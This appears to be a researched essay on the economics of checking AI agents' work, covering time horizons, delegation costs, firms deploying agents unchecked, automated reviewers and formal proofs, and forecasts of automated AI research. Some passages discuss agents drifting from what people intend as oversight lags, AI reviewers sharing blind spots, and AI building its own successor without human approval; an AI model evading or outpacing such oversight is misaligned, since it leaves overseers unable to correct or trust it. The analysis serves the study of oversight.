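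Dismissal works like a large deduction from pay. Suppose losing her job would cost the worker $50,000, and one in 50 of the errors she misses is discovered and gets her fired. Each missed error then costs her $1,000 on average, enough to keep her checking until the error rate falls to about 0.125%. But with an error rate of 1% and 100 items a day, even someone who checks everything will lose her job after an average of 250 working days, compared with 50 for someone who checks nothing. An employer that fired people on this basis would keep losing good checkers and would have to pay more to replace them.

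The theory therefore fits contract work paid by the item better than salaried jobs, where people have careers and reputations to protect. Even in salaried jobs, motivation may not be enough. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Naito also notes that people miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. If a worker finds only 40% of errors at an error rate of 1%, the bonus she needs doubles to $250.

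Overestimating the AI, which Qi and Wang study, also raises the bonus needed to get a worker to check. A worker who thinks the AI errs on 0.1% of items when the true rate is 1% needs a bonus of $1,250 instead of $125, so telling her the true rate may be much cheaper than paying her more.

### Rare failures and the loss of practice

When an AI fails, someone may have to do the task without it, and people who seldom do the task get worse at it. Singh and colleagues model a firm that decides how much of the work to route through a worker who is less productive than the AI. Involving her lowers output today but maintains the skill she will need when the AI fails. Her skill holds steady only if her share of the work is at least

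h = γ/(φe + γ),

where e is the AI's failure rate, γ measures how fast skill fades, and φ how fast practice builds it. As failures become rarer, h rises toward 100%. The firm, meanwhile, has less reason to provide the practice because it will need her skill less often.

*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) estimates h at 75% for software development, assuming a 30% failure rate, and 92% for radiology, assuming 10%. With γ and φ unchanged, a 3% failure rate in software would raise h to 97%. A firm that gave people that much of the work would lose most of the benefit of using AI.

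These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. If people learn half as much from checking a correct output as from dealing with a failure, the figure for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. The requirement still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn as much from checking correct outputs as from dealing with failures.

Some evidence suggests that skills do fade when people rely on AI. In one study, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI. After routine exposure to AI, the share in colonoscopies done without it was 22.4%. The study was observational, and Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the drop. Singh and colleagues also cite a study in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new code library gained little speed and became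 worse at reading and debugging code unaided. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that when skill depends on practice, more AI assistance can lower productivity.

Supervision also gets more expensive when workers lose skill. If a worker takes twice as long to check and finds 40% of errors instead of 80%, the bonus she needs at an error rate of 1% rises from $125 to $500.

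Employers can preserve workers' skills by having them handle some cases without AI or commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. Employers may hesitate to pay for this practice because workers can take their skills to a competitor. But Singh and colleagues find that competition for workers can also encourage employers to provide it, since people prefer jobs that build skills. In their model, a firm whose workers cannot leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, while a firm that competes for workers may give more practice to the most skilled.

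## How reliability on long tasks sets the cost of an agent

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but most of the calculations so far use a single rate for tasks of every size. The person delegating pays for every failed attempt, including the time spent discovering the failure, so an agent can be cheaper than a person on a four-hour task but more expensive on an eight-hour one.

### What a time horizon measures

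An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled human needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours, however long the agent itself runs. METR fits a curve of success rates against the logarithm of the human time and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50%. It publishes estimates for new models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, though it skips some releases.

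METR reports the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate, but many jobs need much higher reliability. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They could not confidently measure 95% horizons because they had too few tasks.

A 99% horizon is even harder to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds on at least 99% of four-hour tasks, a tester would need to see it complete about 300 varied ones in a row. METR's January 2026 task set had 228 tasks of all lengths. And if the scoring is wrong on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent scores only 98% and appears to have no 99% horizon. Anyone who needs 99% reliability therefore has to extrapolate from lower success rates, and the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

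### A half-life for AI agents

The simplest shape comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. An agent that completes a day's work with 50% probability then completes two days' work with 25% probability, because it has to succeed on both Monday and Tuesday. With a 50% horizon of T, the probability of success on a task of length t is

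p = 2^(−t/T).

T is the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. Solving for t gives the longest task on which the agent reaches a required success rate p:

t = T × log₂(1/p).

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. An agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks would therefore reach 99% reliability only on tasks of three and a half minutes or less.

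A constant failure rate would make sense if a long task were a chain of smaller ones and failing any of them ruined the whole. It would also suggest that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes. Ord found that a constant-rate curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter, but he presented the constant rate only as a rough description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 rather than the 0.32 that a constant rate predicts.

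People's success rates fell more slowly with task length. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but the measured rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, though the same pattern would appear if each person had a constant failure rate and that rate varied from person to person.

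### The cost of one finished task

The half-life model leads directly to a rough model of costs. Suppose a person checks every attempt, the check finds every failure, and the agent starts again from nothing after each one. With success rate p, it needs 1/p attempts on average, which is 2^(t/T). If human labor costs w dollars an hour, the agent costs a dollars per hour of task length, and checking takes a share r of the task length, then the expected cost of one success is

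(a + rw) × t × 2^(t/T).

Doing the task by hand costs wt, which rises in proportion to length, while the agent's cost rises exponentially.

For example, let T be 4 hours, w $100, a $5 and r a quarter. Each attempt costs $30 per hour of task length, of which $25 is for checking. A four-hour task costs $120 per attempt and needs two attempts on average, so the agent costs $240 in total, compared with $400 by hand. An eight-hour task costs $240 per attempt and needs four attempts on average, so the agent costs $960, compared with $800 by hand.

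The two costs are equal when

t = T × log₂(w/(a + rw)),

which is 6.9 hours here. At that length the agent succeeds 30% of the time, the break-even reliability at these prices. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Longest task worth delegating | Cost of an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 hours | $960 |
| The agent is free | 8.0 hours | $800 |
| Checking takes a tenth of task length | 10.9 hours | $480 |
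| The 50% horizon doubles to 8 hours | 13.9 hours | $480 |
| Half of the first failed attempt is usable | 18.3 hours | $420 |

Making the agent free barely moves the boundary, because most of the money goes to the person who checks the work. Cheaper checking moves it more, but each halving of the cost per attempt adds only one horizon, or four hours. The boundary grows in proportion to the horizon.

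Reusing failed work has the largest effect in this example. The first attempt at the eight-hour task costs $240 and fails three times in four. If half of the failed work is sound, a four-hour task remains, which costs another $240 on average, so the average total is $240 + 0.75 × $240, or $420. This assumes that the check shows which half is sound, but finding the fault in a failed attempt may take much longer than noticing that it failed.

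The checking share of a quarter is realistic for some work, since it was 27% in the GDPval benchmark. The agent's $5 cost is less certain. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, enough to pay for 230 hours of human work at $100 an hour. If the agent in the example cost $60 per hour of task length, delegation would save money only on tasks shorter than about 56 minutes.

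Tasks can also be too short to delegate, since giving instructions takes time however small the task. If the instructions take ten minutes, tasks shorter than about 15 minutes are quicker to do by hand. With a four-hour horizon, the agent is then worth using on tasks between about 15 minutes and just under seven hours.

### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

The cost of long tasks depends on the assumption of a constant failure rate. The Weibull curve, a standard alternative, adds a shape parameter k:

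p = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, success falls more slowly beyond the 50% horizon but is lower on tasks shorter than the horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Hamilton that put k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which corresponds to a k between about 0.63 and 0.82 and so agrees with Hamilton's range for models.

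The table compares the two curves at the prices used above, again with a four-hour horizon.

| Task length | By hand | Agent, constant rate | Agent, Weibull with k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $36 (84% success) | $39 (77%) |
| 4 hours | $400 | $240 (50%) | $240 (50%) |
| 8 hours | $800 | $960 (25%) | $740 (32%) |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $7,680 (6%) | $2,990 (16%) |

The Weibull curve raises the longest task worth delegating modestly, from 6.9 hours to 8.8, but it greatly shortens the 99% horizon, from T/69 to about T/420.

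Ord has since accepted that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, and concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the data do not support the conclusion that it falls. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent then completes 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour ones. A single constant rate that matched the four-hour result would give only 20% at eight hours, so the failure rate seems to fall with length even though it is constant within every task. This happens because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by four hours, so almost all the successes at eight hours come from easy ones.

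Zhao also tried to work out from METR's repeated runs of the same tasks how the failure rate really changes during a task. Under several assumptions, the rate rose during at least part of a task for all five leading models in METR's older data, and for three of the five models that could be tested in the newer data. One assumption is that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour, but Zhao's own experiments cast doubt on this.

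For a task of a given length, the cost of a single attempt depends only on the overall success rate, so a buyer can use a fitted curve without knowing what causes its shape. But the cause matters when an attempt fails and someone has to decide what to do next.

### Retrying a failed task or splitting it up

An agent that has failed once at a task is likely to fail again, but the cost model assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In METR's data, an agent's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, according to figures cited by Zhao. The share would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

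In the extreme case, an agent with a four-hour horizon always solves the same half of four-hour tasks and never solves the other half. Retrying is useless, so the best plan is to let the agent try once and do the task by hand if it fails. This costs $120 + 0.5 × $400, or $320, instead of $240. Delegation still saves money, but only half as much. The longest task worth delegating stays at 6.9 hours, because a single attempt saves money on average whenever its chance of success exceeds 30%.

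The truth probably lies between these two cases. Suppose the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across four-hour tasks. It then succeeds on 50% of first attempts, 33% of second attempts after one failure, and 25% of third attempts after two. With a break-even rate of 30%, it is worth retrying once and then giving up, which costs $313 on average. That is only $7 less than giving up after the first failure, so on these figures a company that budgets for unlimited cheap retries would overestimate its savings.

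Splitting the task may work better. If each piece needs half an hour of instructions, at $50, and a person checks each piece before the agent starts the next, the eight-hour task costs about $531 in three pieces, compared with $1,010 in one. Eight pieces cost $685 because more of the money goes to instructions. Splitting only works for tasks that divide cleanly. In Becker's example, a developer has to study the first half of a job before doing the second, and a reviewer would have to do the same before checking it.

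Zhao's experiments suggest a further reason to split long tasks. They used a chain of arithmetic steps, each of which multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. Those 24 steps were identical in both tasks, so the longer task had made them harder. Three further experiments, one with another developer's model, showed the same effect. Much of it came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

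When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate fell to about what it was on a short task. In ordinary work, someone would have to check that the intermediate result was correct to get this gain. The experiments used small models on artificial arithmetic, so they do not show how large the effect is for an agent working in a real repository.

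### Horizons in late 2026

The half-life model was fitted to models with horizons of an hour or less, and horizons have since grown much longer. METR's latest results appear in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time in Ord's paper was seven months.

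If the agent had a 40-hour horizon and prices stayed the same, the longest task worth delegating would be about 69 hours long. The tasks such an agent completes with high reliability are far shorter.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant rate | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6 minutes |
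| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 13 seconds |

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an agent would reach a 99% success rate on week-long tasks in about 22 months under a constant failure rate, or about 31 months under the Weibull curve. Both figures assume that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, but nobody has measured the trend at 99%.

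The estimates have become less certain because the best models now solve most of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the cost model, the longest task worth delegating to that agent could be anywhere from 9 to 115 hours. METR has few very long tasks, and it had to estimate the human time for many of them instead of measuring it.

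ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in human task times as large as the differences between individual people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 40 hours could then mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is much better established than the horizons themselves.

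The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily with length. Most of the 99% horizons in the table above fall in or near that range, but both curves are built on the assumption that agents succeed more often on shorter tasks. For a job of a few minutes, a user would learn more from the agent's record on that kind of job than from either formula.

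METR's original tasks all had answers that a computer could score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse on those that required judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. A low success rate is especially expensive on such work, because no automated test can reject the failures and an expert has to read every one.

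Good automatic tests can make longer tasks worth giving to an agent. Cotra points out that agents have built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. On a well-specified project of this kind, tests can expose a fault as soon as it appears, and the agent can repair it without starting again. Because checking takes little effort and most of the failed work is reused, the boundary for such a project lies well beyond what the agent's horizon alone would imply.

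### How reliable an agent has to be before people use it

At the prices used here, an agent needs to succeed 30% of the time if a person checks its work, and far more often if nobody does. If an undetected error in a four-hour task costs $10,000, a $100 check that finds a failure saves about $9,600, because the person can redo the task for $400. Checking stops being worthwhile only when the agent succeeds about 99% of the time. With a constant failure rate, reaching that level on four-hour tasks takes a 50% horizon of about 276 hours, or seven work weeks. With the Weibull curve, it takes about 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

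No study has directly measured how high an agent's success rate must be before people adopt it, but developers' behavior gives some evidence. Most developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using Cursor even though they had accepted less than half of its suggestions. Because they overestimated the time it saved, their choice shows that they would tolerate this acceptance rate, but not that the tool was worth using.

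In a more recent case, OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Yet without human help, agents complete only 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen, citing OpenAI's figures. People who can inspect the result evidently adopt agents that fail more often than they succeed. OpenAI's researchers may be unusually tolerant of failure, since they work for a company that makes agents and want to find out what its models can do.

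The evidence for a requirement near 99% is weaker. Becker's range of 95–99% for suggestions accepted without much checking was only a guess. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands also suggests that many people stop checking well before an agent is reliable enough to justify it, so the reliability at which people stop checking is a poor measure of the reliability they need.

The 46% average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. If each attempt costs $30 per hour of task length and retries are independent, an hour's worth of finished work would cost $38 for the checks on training runs and $120 for the inference code, compared with $100 by hand. A researcher who delegated both because agents succeed about half the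 time overall would spend more on the inference code than if she had written it herself.

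## What checking costs imply for forecasts of agent deployment

Any forecast of how fast agents will spread depends on an assumption, stated or not, about how much of their work people must check. If people have to check most of it, the number of people who can do so limits how much work agents can take over; otherwise, the main limits are what agents can do and what they cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, models the whole economy around this difference. They predict that firms will deploy agents without checking their work rather than wait until they can, and that other people will bear much of the cost.

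### What agents can do and what people can check

The model ranks all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. An agent does a task of difficulty i at a cost of i/K, where K combines computing power and the knowledge available to AI. A person checks the result at a cost of wt/S, where w is the wage, t is the delay before anyone can tell whether the result was right, and S is the checkers' experience.

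The delay before the outcome is known can be milliseconds, as when a compiler reports an error in a program, or years, as with a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count those years as a cost, even though nobody spends them actively checking, because someone is liable for a possible error the whole time. Experienced people can often foresee the outcome, which shortens the wait, but they also earn more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, checking gets more expensive.

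An agent is cheaper than a person if i/K is below the wage. Checking is affordable if wt/S is below B, the most a firm will pay for it. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on which of these two conditions they meet.

| | People can afford to check | People cannot afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Agent is not cheaper | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

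A long-term business strategy might fall in the Runaway Risk Zone because an agent can write one in minutes, but its quality may not be clear for years.

Suppose that difficulty and delay are unrelated, delays are spread evenly from zero to ten days, and it is practical for people to check tasks with delays of up to six days. The table gives shares of all tasks.

| | Agents are cheaper | Agents are cheaper, people can check | Agents are cheaper, people cannot check |
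|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| K triples | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Agents are cheaper at everything | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| The same, but experience halves | 100% | 30% | 70% |

People's experience might fall as agents take over their work, because skills fade without practice. In the model, experience eventually halves if agents do half of the work that people used to learn from and no training replaces it. Better records of what an agent did can offset some of this loss by shortening the delay, since halving the delay has the same effect as doubling experience.

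### Why firms would deploy without checking, and who pays

In the core equations, agents do every task they can do more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone can check the result. Catalini and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: competitors will use the cheaper method, and a firm keeps the savings while sharing the losses with others.

Suppose an agent saves a firm $100 on a task, and a check that finds every error costs $150. The agent is wrong 2% of the time and each uncaught error costs $10,000, so the expected loss without a check is $200. The firm bears a quarter of that loss, and its customers and the public bear the rest.

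| | Firm | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent, checked | −$50 | $0 | −$50 |
| Agent, unchecked | +$50 | −$150 | −$100 |

The firm gains most by using the agent unchecked, although working by hand would be better for everyone overall. If the firm had to bear more than half of the loss, it would go back to working by hand. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make firms pay for errors by unchecked agents, and insurance that prices the risk.

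They call the losses a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks useful when it arrives. Its size is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of agent labor, s the share of it that people can check, and τ the degree to which agents do what people intended, from 0 to 1. With τ = 0.9, s = 0.6 and L = 1,000, the loss is 40. If agent labor grows fivefold while the checkable share falls to 0.3, the loss rises almost ninefold, to 350.

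One of their historical examples does not quite fit. In 2021 the property company Zillow closed Zillow Offers, which had relied on an algorithm that systematically overvalued homes. Zillow itself bore much of the resulting loss, so firms may also deploy unreliable systems because they misjudge the error rate, and liability rules would do less to prevent that.

The model also understates the value of unchecked work, because only checked work adds to output in its equations. If the agent in the example were wrong 0.5% of the time instead of 2%, the expected loss would be $50, and using it unchecked would leave everyone as a group $50 better off than doing the work by hand. Whether a large Runaway Risk Zone is a disaster or mostly a saving depends on how often unchecked agents are wrong and how much their errors cost.

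### Three forecasts

The model is compatible with several futures, depending on what happens to checking.

| Forecast | Agent use | Human checking per unit of output | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking slows deployment | Grows only as fast as people can check | Stays about the same | Use grows quickly while human review falls |
| Deployment continues with less checking | Grows as fast as cost and ability allow | Falls | Firms hold capable agents back, or losses force them to |
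| Machines take over checking | Grows as fast as cost and ability allow | Falls, but automated checks replace it | Automated checks miss many costly errors |

#### Checking slows deployment

In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the effort of making AI output trustworthy a "verification tax". Earlier computers made it faster to calculate and to find information, and people could mostly rely on the results if the inputs were right. AI writes the memo or the code and can make plausible mistakes, so the person checking it still needs the expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

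Frey expects this to matter most where someone has to answer for the outcome, as in law, medicine and regulated finance. Courts, insurers and professional bodies change their rules much more slowly than AI companies release models. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Pethokoukis (2026) similarly argues that American companies won't hand over control just because a model sets a new record on METR's tests.

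The productivity figures so far are consistent with this. Frey reports that US labor productivity grew by only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025, on a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. But much of the growth in agent use came later, and slow adoption for any other reason would produce the same figures.

One of Frey's own examples suggests the opposite. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with fabricated citations and other AI errors, which opposing counsel discovered. The verification tax didn't slow the firm down, because it filed the motion without finding the errors.

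#### Deployment continues with less checking

The fall in human review at the company that He and colleagues studied is the clearest case of deployment growing faster than checking. Data from Anthropic's API suggest something similar. According to The Decoder, in early 2026 people had some form of oversight over 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If the difficulty of checking kept people from deploying agents, one would expect agents doing the hardest work to be supervised most closely.

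The comparison is between different tasks, though, and automatic tests can do much of the checking on some complex ones, such as compilers.

Spending has also grown quickly. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times in the part of 2026 that the data cover. The number of people qualified to check AI output cannot have grown nearly as fast. Revenue is a loose measure of agent use because it includes chatbots, and people may buy much more output than they use, as the low pass-through from code to releases suggests. Still, sales probably could not have grown this fast if customers had insisted on checking everything.

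This forecast is strongest where errors are rare, minor or slow to appear. It is weaker for firms that would quickly lose money or customers after an error, because they would notice the harm from skipping the check.

#### Machines take over checking

If machines could check agents' work well, firms would not have to choose between deploying agents slowly and deploying them unchecked. Automated code reviewers and Claude Code's auto mode already do some of this checking, but they are AI models themselves. Catalini and colleagues warn that a reviewer trained like the agent it checks may share its blind spots.

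In their model, the degree to which agents do what people intend settles at

τ = h/(h + ηg),

where h is human oversight time, g is the gap between what agents can do and what people can check, and η measures how strongly that gap pulls agents off course. With h = 0.2, η = 0.5 and g = 0.4, τ is 50%. Suppose AI checking cuts the gap to 0.1 but multiplies η by a penalty for shared errors. If the penalty is 2, τ rises to 67%, and if it is 10, τ falls to 29%. In general, AI checking helps only if it shrinks the gap by a larger factor than the penalty. Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty is far above 1, so their pessimism about AI checking is an assumption rather than a result.

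A formal proof avoids much of this problem. It shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test tries only some inputs. A proof checker, a conventional program that follows fixed rules of logic, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, so it doesn't matter if an unreliable AI wrote it.

Formal verification used to be "too expensive for almost everyone", as Smith (2026) put it in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system, for example, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented Claude's proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, a joint project with the company Theorem.

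The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automated step turned each existing test into a formal statement that the test program would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. Claude then proved the statement for the compiled program, as the processor would run it. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, but nobody has to read them because a proof checker checks them. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed.

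Someone still has to decide what to prove. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, and the formal specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and no proof checker will detect that this requirement is missing.

The same gap exists in the 123 libraries. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, and the proofs cover only the code that the test programs run. Anthropic's team went further with a compression component of the Linux kernel, proving that it follows the published standard for its data format. That standard was already a written agreement on what the program should do. A proof could show that pressing the export button in the first example never crashes the program, but not that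 the developer's colleagues wanted those columns in the file.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck will be writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the sorting example shows why they are right. An AI can also draft the specification, but if it misunderstands the request, it may make the same mistake in both the program and the specification.

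The savings therefore depend on how much of a check a proof can replace. In the two-hour example, where a 30-minute check limited the speedup to a factor of 3, a proof that replaces 20 minutes of the check raises the limit to 6. If the developer then needs 15 minutes to make sure the specification is right, the limit falls to about 3.4.

### AI laboratories as a test

AI laboratories use agents more heavily than almost any other employer, so if human checking limits deployment, the effect should appear there early. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code. The paper also quotes Anthropic's prediction that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

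Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, and that AI at least collaborated on more than 90%. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. So even this 26% includes some supervision by definition, though Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve a result without understanding it.

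The best evidence on whether review has become a bottleneck is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

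That counts against the idea that human review is already a hard limit. However, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including details about bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment and can't see what it learned about review.

The laboratories seem to have avoided a review bottleneck partly by automating review and partly by doing less of it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption that Anthropic has reached, in which automated reviews and limits on the agents' inputs serve as safeguards and people step in only for exceptions. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Both are individuals' remarks, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, and neither laboratory has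 published figures on how much of its code people read.

Individual speed has risen much more than the overall pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Time spent on review could explain the gap between that figure and the twofold rise in overall pace, but so could a shortage of computing power.

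Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes progress in AI to more computing power for training and better methods. If training power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A tenfold speedup of researchers could therefore only double the pace of progress, even if review took no time.

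AI research is also unusually easy to check in some respects, because an experiment often ends in a score. But a score may miss errors that take longer to appear. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in research code can end up in a trained model, where they may be hard to detect and expensive to remove. METR's estimate relies heavily on benchmark scores, so it could show rapid progress while such flaws accumulate.

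### How a forecast changes with the assumption about supervision

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd that extends the trend in Anthropic's data. If the trend held, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. In this forecast, Todd measures automation by the share of work Claude leads, but does not specify how much human time supervising that work will take, which greatly affects the result.

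Suppose Claude leads a share f of the work, and supervising it takes a fraction r of the time that doing it by hand would take. If nothing else changes, output per person is multiplied by

1/(1 − f + fr).

| Share of work Claude leads | No supervision | r = 10% | r = 25% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
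| 100% | no limit | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The assumption about supervision makes little difference at today's share of 26%, but at 95% it determines whether the increase is twentyfold or less than twofold. Two forecasters who agree on how fast Claude will take over research could therefore still disagree by a factor of ten about the resulting increase. The formula leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it would lower the largest figures.

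Supervision also limits the share of tasks worth giving to an agent. Suppose the time spent instructing, waiting and checking is spread evenly across tasks, from 0% to 100% of the manual time. By the break-even condition, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time is then worth using on 80% of tasks, so a trend line that reaches 100% overestimates adoption. This limit rises if people stop checking, or if proofs and automated reviewers do the checking for them.

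In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the likelihood at 60% or more that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. Laboratories would still have to decide whether to let it do so. In 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. If laboratories followed that rule, research with no human involved would not happen by 2028 even if Clark is right about the technology. The pace of research would then depend on whether people carefully examined the work before approving it or just signed off on it.

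The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast, which Catalini and colleagues discuss, is at the other extreme. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He lowers this to less than 0.53% because many tasks lack an objective measure of success from which AI could learn. Assuming that every task had such a measure would add back only a little over a tenth of a percentage point, so most of the difference between his forecast and Clark's must come from other assumptions, such as how many tasks AI will be able to do.

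### Work without automatic tests

Software engineering accounted for almost half of agents' actions through Anthropic's API in early 2026, according to The Decoder. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. A forecast based on software engineering may therefore be a poor guide to other fields.

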